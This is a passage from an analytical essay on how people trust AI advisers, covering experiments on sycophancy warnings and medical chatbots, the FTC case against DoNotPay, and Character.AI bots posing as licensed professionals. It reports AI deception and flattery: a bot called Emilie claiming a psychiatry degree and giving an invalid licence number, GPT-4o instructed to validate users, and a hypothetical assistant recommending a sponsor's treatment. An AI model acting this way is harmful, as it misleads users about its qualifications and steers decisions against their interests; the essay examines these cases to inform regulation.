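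Many chatbots also display their reasoning, or show words such as "analysing" while they work. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that this makes a system look like someone thinking a problem through, although the visible steps may not match the process that produced the answer. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but cites an earlier finding that even a random explanation can make people trust an output. It also acknowledges that visible reasoning may not always increase deference.

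Visible steps could also help users find mistakes, but they didn't help much in the study by Warren and colleagues. The wrong physics answer stated that acceleration equals mass times force. Under Newton's law it equals force divided by mass, so anyone who remembered the law could have caught the error. Yet among people who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between ratings for right and wrong answers was not reliably larger for physics than for plants or drugs, perhaps because few people checked the working.

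### Warmth, length and labels

A friendlier adviser isn't always more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain about flood defences in an invented city. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some assistants used praise and emojis, some explained things in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, and some did both.

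Warmth or personalisation alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive, measured on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. The plain assistant was the most persuasive, and one with both features did about as well. Neither feature measurably changed people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

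The researchers made up the project and the arguments on both sides, so there was no correct answer. The switching therefore shows that the assistant influenced people, but not that they deferred to it too much. The assistant also spoke last, and there was no human critic for comparison. More worryingly, people who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow it.

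Evidence on the effect of answer length is thin. The personalised answers were about 21 words longer. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer statistically significant. But length and readability had changed along with warmth and personalisation, so the adjustment can't show which of them mattered. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', but they also contained better arguments, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

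People trust a text less when they are told it comes from AI. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written by professionals or by a language model, sometimes labelled with the wrong source. People trusted the model's texts more than the professionals', but they trusted texts labelled as AI less than texts labelled as human.

How people think of AI may also affect how much they rely on it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people more likely to attribute mental capacities such as intentions to the models. In a second study, of 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This caution is helpful because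 such answers are visibly faulty.

### Warnings about flattery

Legislators in California and New York have taken up warning labels as a remedy in bills on AI companions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable.

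A quarter of the participants saw no label. Another quarter saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the last group's banner also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But participants remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

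The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the warnings barely changed opinions of the chatbot either. They lowered ratings of its trustworthiness and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which could be due to chance but could also be a real effect of up to 0.20. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from the warnings but not a small one, and it doesn't clearly show that they changed opinions of the chatbot without reducing its influence.

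Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the labels did not reduce. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but assume it is honest with them personally. Warnings and labels also did little to help the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. For both problems, changing what the model says looks more promising than warning people about it.

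### Good advice that people don't use

People also ignore good advice from machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the alternative. Later work found "algorithm appreciation" in other settings, where people preferred a computer's advice to a person's.

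Dropping an adviser after one error makes sense if it is usually wrong, but not if it is right nine times out of ten. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's trust in the chatbot rose by less than half a point out of five when they learned that its answer was right, and fell by 1.4 points when they learned that it was wrong. One wrong answer can justify a large drop in trust if the user expected no errors, but a user who reacts this way to every error will also abandon some good advisers.

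The largest test with the general public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

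| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were more likely to name a relevant condition. All three models are now old, but they did so much better alone than people did using them that gaps in the models' medical knowledge can't explain the difference.

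Part of the problem was that people often gave the models incomplete descriptions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with one, and the user later added more in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

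But people often didn't use good advice. The models' responses included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so roughly half or more of the people who saw one left it out of their answer. They had some reason for doubt, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant. But only 39% of the conditions people wrote down were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

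On this measure, people would have done better to defer completely. Someone who copied down every suggestion the chatbot made would have included a relevant condition about two thirds of the time. The scoring favored this strategy, because one relevant condition was enough for credit. Irrelevant conditions didn't lower the score, but a real patient would suffer from worrying about every disease a chatbot mentioned.

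Doctors show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat the model. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI helped doctors whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors using the AI did no better than the AI alone.

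If a doctor and an AI together do only as well as the AI alone, the doctor's changes must introduce about as many errors as they remove. These trials used written cases, which give the model well-organized facts. Doctors may add more when they can examine the patient.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the same group of doctors deferred too little to AI on some questions and too much on others. They rejected 36% of the correct advice they needed and accepted 35% of the wrong advice. Urging them to trust AI more would reduce the first figure and probably raise the second, and urging caution would do the reverse. They need a better way to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

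### Does misplaced trust in AI spread?

All of these experiments paired one person with one adviser. In a population, trust in a false authority can grow as people copy one another or choose new advisers using standards set by bad ones. There is less direct evidence on whether the same happens with AI.

People trust AI advisers from the start. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any record with that person. Good arguments explain some of this, and because of the experiment's design, most of the answers the AI defended in those conversations were true. But participants may also have trusted it for reasons from outside the experiment. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and a newcomer could treat this as evidence of quality, as the townspeople did with the healer's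 full waiting room, even though those users may mostly know that it is good at simpler tasks, such as rewording emails.

Trust in an adviser can also spread from one subject to another. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns that users who see a system do well at a narrow task may infer that it is competent more broadly. False human authorities often gain trust the same way, as the chemist Linus Pauling did with vitamin C. A chatbot makes this inference easier because it answers questions about chemistry and vitamins in the same window and the same tone.

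Lange argues that AI authority can reinforce itself, because systems that select and summarise what people read also shape the background knowledge people use to judge those systems. This resembles Nguyen's runaway echo chamber, in which bad advice makes a client worse at choosing advisers. Lange offers no measurements, and in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, trust started high and stayed level when participants got no feedback. However, five conversations in one sitting are too few to rule out growth in trust over months of use.

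Their results fit Nguyen's account of cognitive islands, which are fields where outsiders can't test an expert's claims. Students could tell good advisers from bad ones only when they learned the correct answers. We should therefore expect misplaced trust in AI to last longest in subjects where outcomes are slow to appear, ambiguous or invisible.

### Many users, few models

When many people rely on the same adviser, they can all be misled at once, even if none of them copies anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different doctor whether two drugs are safe together, and each doctor has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 people will get the wrong answer, and if they compare notes with friends, they will soon find that doctors disagree. Now suppose all 1,000 ask one model, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong but always gives the same answer. The expected number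 of wrong answers is still 100, but now there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is, in which case comparing notes won't reveal the error.

Real models are less uniform than this, and the two people with symptoms of a brain bleed got inconsistent answers. Such inconsistency is bad for the person who gets the wrong answer, but it gives other users a chance to notice the problem. Flattery offers less of this protection than one might expect, since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people's choices converged.

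Suppose a user checks one model's answer against another's, and each model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares independent models with models whose results are correlated, using the two estimates from Sánchez's tests.

| Correlation between the models' results | When the first is wrong, chance that the second is too | When they agree, chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
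| 0 | 20% | 94% |
| 0.21 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.43 | 54% | 87% |

Agreement between two models still raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to at least 87%. But Lange tells users to hold back when a comparable authority disagrees, and how well this works depends on how independent the second authority is. With a correlation of 0.43, a second model would agree with the first model's wrong answers more than half the time. A doctor who examines the patient without first seeing the model's answer would be a better check than another chatbot, even if she is slightly less accurate.

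Errors could also pass from one system to another through the web. For example, a chatbot might give a blogger the wrong dose of a drug, and the blogger might publish it. A second chatbot could then find the post and repeat the dose with a link. To a reader, two chatbots and a published source would seem to agree, although all three rely on the same mistake. Clicking the link wouldn't expose the mistake, because the blog does give that dose. Most people wouldn't click it anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI Overviews to check the source.

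These experiments don't show how often such loops occur. Researchers could find out by collecting false claims that first appeared in a chatbot's answers, then looking for them in later web pages and in newer models' answers.

One advantage of shared models over a profession whose members have copied one another is that a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for every user at once. It took a long time to change the minds of all the surgeons who removed children's tonsils unnecessarily. However, correcting a model would not correct the pages that had already repeated its mistake.

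## What happens when an AI system is presented as a doctor, lawyer or therapist?

A developer can correct a model's mistake for all its users at once, and a company can just as easily change what those users think they are talking to. Someone can present the model behind a homework helper as a "lawyer" by putting that word on a website, or as a "psychiatrist" by typing a line of instructions. The model didn't choose the title, so to judge such cases we need to know who gave it the title, what they knew, and what the law can do about it.

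### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". For $36 every two months, it offered American consumers contracts, demand letters and help suing in small claims court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, concluded that the service did not work like a lawyer. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short description of what had happened. The chatbot asked if they had further questions or concerns, but replied to anything they wrote by saying they could update their personal details in the settings menu. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

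Another feature promised to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the customer's email address. The company's own website attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* a quotation comparing the robot favourably with human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a platform where young people post their own writing.

DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features performed like a lawyer, and had not employed or retained any lawyers to check them. Its managers may have sincerely believed in the product, as quacks do, or they may never have asked themselves whether it was good enough. The FTC didn't need to find out, because American law requires a company to have evidence for a claim like this before advertising it, even if its managers sincerely believe the claim.

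The company's continued use of the slogan is harder to explain as an honest mistake. In January 2022 the chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which was investigating the service, to stop calling it the first robot lawyer, but the company kept doing so. In June 2023 it told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but the FTC found the phrase in app stores that November. Still, the company may have believed the slogan was true even as it broke the promise.

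The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, about what 900 subscribers paid in a year. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids it to claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it can support the claim with tests or studies of a kind that the profession accepts as reliable. The same condition applies if the company sells medical or psychological services.

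DoNotPay misled customers about what its "robot lawyer" could do. They already knew it was not human, so a notice that they were talking to an AI would not have helped.

### The psychiatrist called Emilie

On Character.AI, by contrast, a machine claimed to be a person with a licence. Users of the site have created more than 18 million chatbot characters for other people to talk to. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups complained to the FTC, and to attorneys general and licensing boards across the country, about "therapy bots" on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, a similar service. They alleged that the bots falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep conversations confidential. TechSpot reported from the complaint that one Character.AI bot, which introduced itself as a licensed therapist, had exchanged 46 million messages with users, and that a Meta therapy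 bot had logged two million interactions. These figures don't show how many people used the bots or how many believed them.

Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, and Pennsylvania sued. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her that he felt sad, empty and tired, and she mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to have practised for seven years. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave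 him an invalid licence number.

The company responds to such complaints by saying that its characters are fiction, and that a notice in every chat tells users that the character is not a real person and that they should not rely on it for professional advice. This defence has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-playing game, and an actor playing a doctor may also invent a licence number. By the state's account, the investigator never asked Emilie whether she was a real person. But a user who asks about a licence in the user's own state may well be trying to leave the role-play, and Emilie's reply gave no sign that it was continuing.

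It is also less clear than it was with DoNotPay who made the false claim. A user presumably wrote Emilie's description, the company's model supplied the medical degree and licence number, and the company ran the site where people searching for psychiatry would find her. Perhaps none of them meant to convince anyone that Emilie was a real psychiatrist. In that case, she could be a false authority for some of the people who consulted her even though no quack or charlatan was involved. Pennsylvania is suing the company for allowing this, and the state's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury.

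White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, found that bots on five sites besides Character.AI, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. On some of these sites, the reporter had to write the description that made the bot a doctor. A user who does that knows she made the doctor up, so she is much less likely to be deceived than someone who finds Emilie through a search.

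### What happened to Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for consumer protections in any sale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the notice, *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had investigated the company and found possible violations, including bots that posed as licensed professionals, but settlement talks had failed. Of the attorneys general, only Kentucky's had sued. The states want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys.

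In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract included none of the states' nine conditions. The company then announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions. Apparently, no court had ruled on Pennsylvania's suit by then.

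The sale is also relevant to the promise of confidentiality that the consumer groups complained about. The new owner will receive adult users' chat histories along with the platform, so that people can continue their conversations. The company stresses that it is not selling the data to a data buyer and that the deal excludes under-18s' accounts. But a person who told a "licensed therapist" about her marriage because it had promised to keep her secrets did not agree to their transfer to a new owner through an auction.

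### Fake doctors with real faces

Sometimes the charlatan is clearly a person, who uses AI to impersonate a real expert. In December 2025 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported on TikTok videos in which somebody had used AI to make real health experts appear to recommend supplements. One of them was David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health, but the fake version of him gave advice about the menopause. The videos directed viewers to the company Wellness Nest, which denied any connection to the videos.

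Someone played the same trick on Pedro Facon, the Belgian official, by distorting a real interview, but the maker of such a video no longer needs one. Looking up the expert again doesn't help. Viewers could not tell who had made the video, and regulators have the same difficulty. Passing off an advertisement as a professor's advice was already deceptive before AI, so it is easier to forbid these videos by law than to find the people who make them.

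### How often do chatbots add a disclaimer?

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general assistant that never claims to be a doctor. Developers could still have it say that it isn't one, and older models did this more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your doctor" alone did not count.

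The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share also fell across the later years, which each include several models.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers on answers about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't fit their breakdown by model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The three other models from 2025 almost never did, so the average across all four is about 10%.

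In a newer count, *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described 19 mental health cases to 41 models, writing each as a clinician, a relative or the patient might. Of 35,055 answers, 11% contained a disclaimer and 85% recommended seeing a professional. The questions and methods differ from those of Sharma and colleagues, so the 11% doesn't mean disclaimers are coming back. The average also hides large differences between models, as these figures for cases in the patient's own words show.

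| Model | Recommended a professional | Disclaimed being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Another language model counted how often the answers advised seeing a professional. In a sample that human coders also read, the model found this advice in 85% of answers, while the coders found it in 74%.

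Advice to see a professional is now so common that it carries little information. If a chatbot gives it to nearly everyone, a patient can't tell from it whether her own case is urgent. A warning that appeared only when a question was beyond the model's competence would be much more useful, but the model would have to be able to detect such questions.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, but in only 66% of answers to people who wrote like clinicians. This is sensible if the writer is a clinician, but the model can't check, and a patient who has picked up the jargon will get fewer warnings.

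Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Warnings and labels have done little to change people's behaviour in experiments, so these disclaimers would probably protect companies more than they protect users.

### Rules about titles and claims

The narrowest legal remedy is to restrict who can use professional titles. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies existing bans on the unlicensed use of health professionals' titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers both the advertising and the system's output. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it.

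A board applying this rule to Emilie would only have to check her claim against the register of licences, without asking what anyone believed or whether her advice was any good. This makes the rule easy to enforce, but also easy to get round. The makers of Dr Vera's app could rename her "Vera, your skin companion" and remove the 20 years' experience from her instructions without improving her bad answers about moles. AB 489 also covers only health care, so it doesn't apply to a robot lawyer.

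Rules on professional titles mostly don't apply to general assistants, because these assistants don't use such titles. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If that is true, ChatGPT was a false authority on his symptoms, whether or not it ever called itself a doctor.

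Advertising law reaches further in one way, because it covers a company's claims about ability as well as titles. But regulators need a claim to act on, and a developer that promises nothing about medicine gives them much less to quote than DoNotPay's website gave the FTC. States are now testing how far consumer protection law extends to general assistants. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that eight states have sued OpenAI under these laws.

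The European Union has concentrated on disclosure. Under AI Act rules that began to apply in August 2026, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rules also normally require people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but a seller dishonest enough to clone a professor to promote supplements is unlikely to comply.

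### Rules about the work

Other laws restrict the work itself, regardless of what it is called. Illinois passed one in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

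A rule like this applies to therapy whatever it is called, so it closes the gap that a change of name leaves in California. But deciding what counts as therapy is difficult. Someone who tells a general chatbot that she can't stop worrying may get a breathing exercise, some questions about her thoughts and a suggestion to write them down. A therapist, a friend or a self-help book might have offered the same.

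Under medical device law in both the United States and the European Union, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker may then have to show regulators evidence that it is safe and works. Of these rules, only this one requires a check of competence before patients use the product. But regulators infer the intended use largely from what the maker says about the product. A company that advertises an app for detecting skin cancer takes on the burden of proof. A company whose general chatbot assesses the same photograph of a patient's skin may avoid that burden by stating that the chatbot is not for diagnosis, even if the company knows that people still use it for that every day.

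| Rule | False authorities it catches | False authorities it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on professional titles | Systems that pose as licensed, whatever their makers believe | Systems that give bad advice without a title |
| Advertising law | Products of companies that claim more than they can prove, like quacks or charlatans | Systems that nobody advertised as experts |
| Duty to disclose AI | Systems that pass for human | Openly artificial ones, such as a robot lawyer |
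| Limits on AI therapy | Any AI therapist, along with any that would have been a real authority | General chatbots that people use as therapists |
| Device approval | Systems that fail tests for their declared medical purpose | Systems with no declared medical purpose |

None of these rules targets a competent adviser that works against its user, such as an assistant that can identify the better treatment but recommends the sponsor's. Advertising law can punish a hidden payment, and a device regulator might notice a bias in its tests, but a title rule doesn't cover a disloyal AI adviser that claims no title.

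### What a licence does for a human expert

Licensing gives people some protection from bad human professionals. A doctor has to pass exams to get a licence. She then owes her patients duties of care and confidentiality, and has to put their interests before her own. If she breaks these duties, a licensing board can identify her and stop her from practising. Licensing doesn't prevent predatory experts, since Nassar had a licence, but it gives victims somewhere to complain.

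Passing an exam would be weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. Examiners ask a doctor a few hundred questions and assume that she can also manage the easier things they didn't ask about. That assumption often fails for models. A model may also change more than a doctor would in the months after the exam. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues audited came in a dated version that the researchers could keep unchanged. The developers of some of the others can change the model without changing its name or telling anyone. Flathers and colleagues also cite recent work in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted although neither the prompt nor the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had changed. A board would therefore have to license a particular version and keep testing it.

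Emilie can't be held to duties or disciplined, so a company has to be. Philosophers who think someone must answer for testimony would presumably welcome that. But the bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on the company. A board can discipline a doctor wherever she works, while a platform and its characters can pass to a new owner who never promised the states anything. For instance, Character.AI's limits on chats with minors are voluntary, and the states point out that a buyer could drop them.

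Utah has tried something closer to a licence. In January 2026 it began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system renews prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. It can't prescribe anything new, and the list leaves out drugs with a high risk of abuse. The company has taken out malpractice insurance for the system.

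These conditions do much of what a licence does, for one narrow task. They test competence on real cases, and the insurance means that somebody can pay if the system harms a patient. But even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and a rare but deadly drug interaction might easily not come up. Whether that is too risky depends on how often doctors make mistakes with renewals and how many patients currently run out of tablets while waiting for a renewal.

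### Do strict rules keep people from getting help?

Those patients are the best argument against strict rules. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a robot lawyer, they would usually have no lawyer at all. In mental health, there is some evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can help. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial in which people with depression used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while staff monitored the conversations. After eight weeks their symptoms had fallen by an average of 51%, far more than among people on a waiting list. That comparison can't show that a chatbot matches a therapist, but it is the right one for people who would otherwise be waiting. Illinois apparently would not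 allow anyone to offer Therabot to the public as a therapist in its own right.

This argument is much weaker against rules on titles and advertising, which still let a model give the same answer about a lease or a panic attack as long as nobody pretends that a lawyer or psychiatrist is giving it. DoNotPay's customers, for example, lost nothing they needed when the company had to drop its slogan.

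Against limits on the work itself, the argument depends on what people would do otherwise. Suppose that people with some problem choose the right course 50% of the time alone, 70% with a chatbot and 90% with a professional. Someone who had no prospect of seeing a professional gains 20 percentage points by using the chatbot, and someone who would have seen one and uses the chatbot instead loses 20. The chatbot does more good than harm if fewer than half of its users are in the second group. (The 70% may be optimistic for members of the public, who in the large British experiment chose the right action no more often with a chatbot than without one.)

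A false title makes this balance worse, because a patient who thinks she has already seen a psychiatrist has less reason to look for one. That is a good case for enforcing title rules strictly, even where the state wants people to have more access to AI advice. Where professionals are scarce and a system has done well in trials, the case for banning it from doing the work is weaker, and something like Utah's approach seems better. That approach would also produce a record of how the system performed while a qualified person was checking it, which neither DoNotPay nor Character.AI had.
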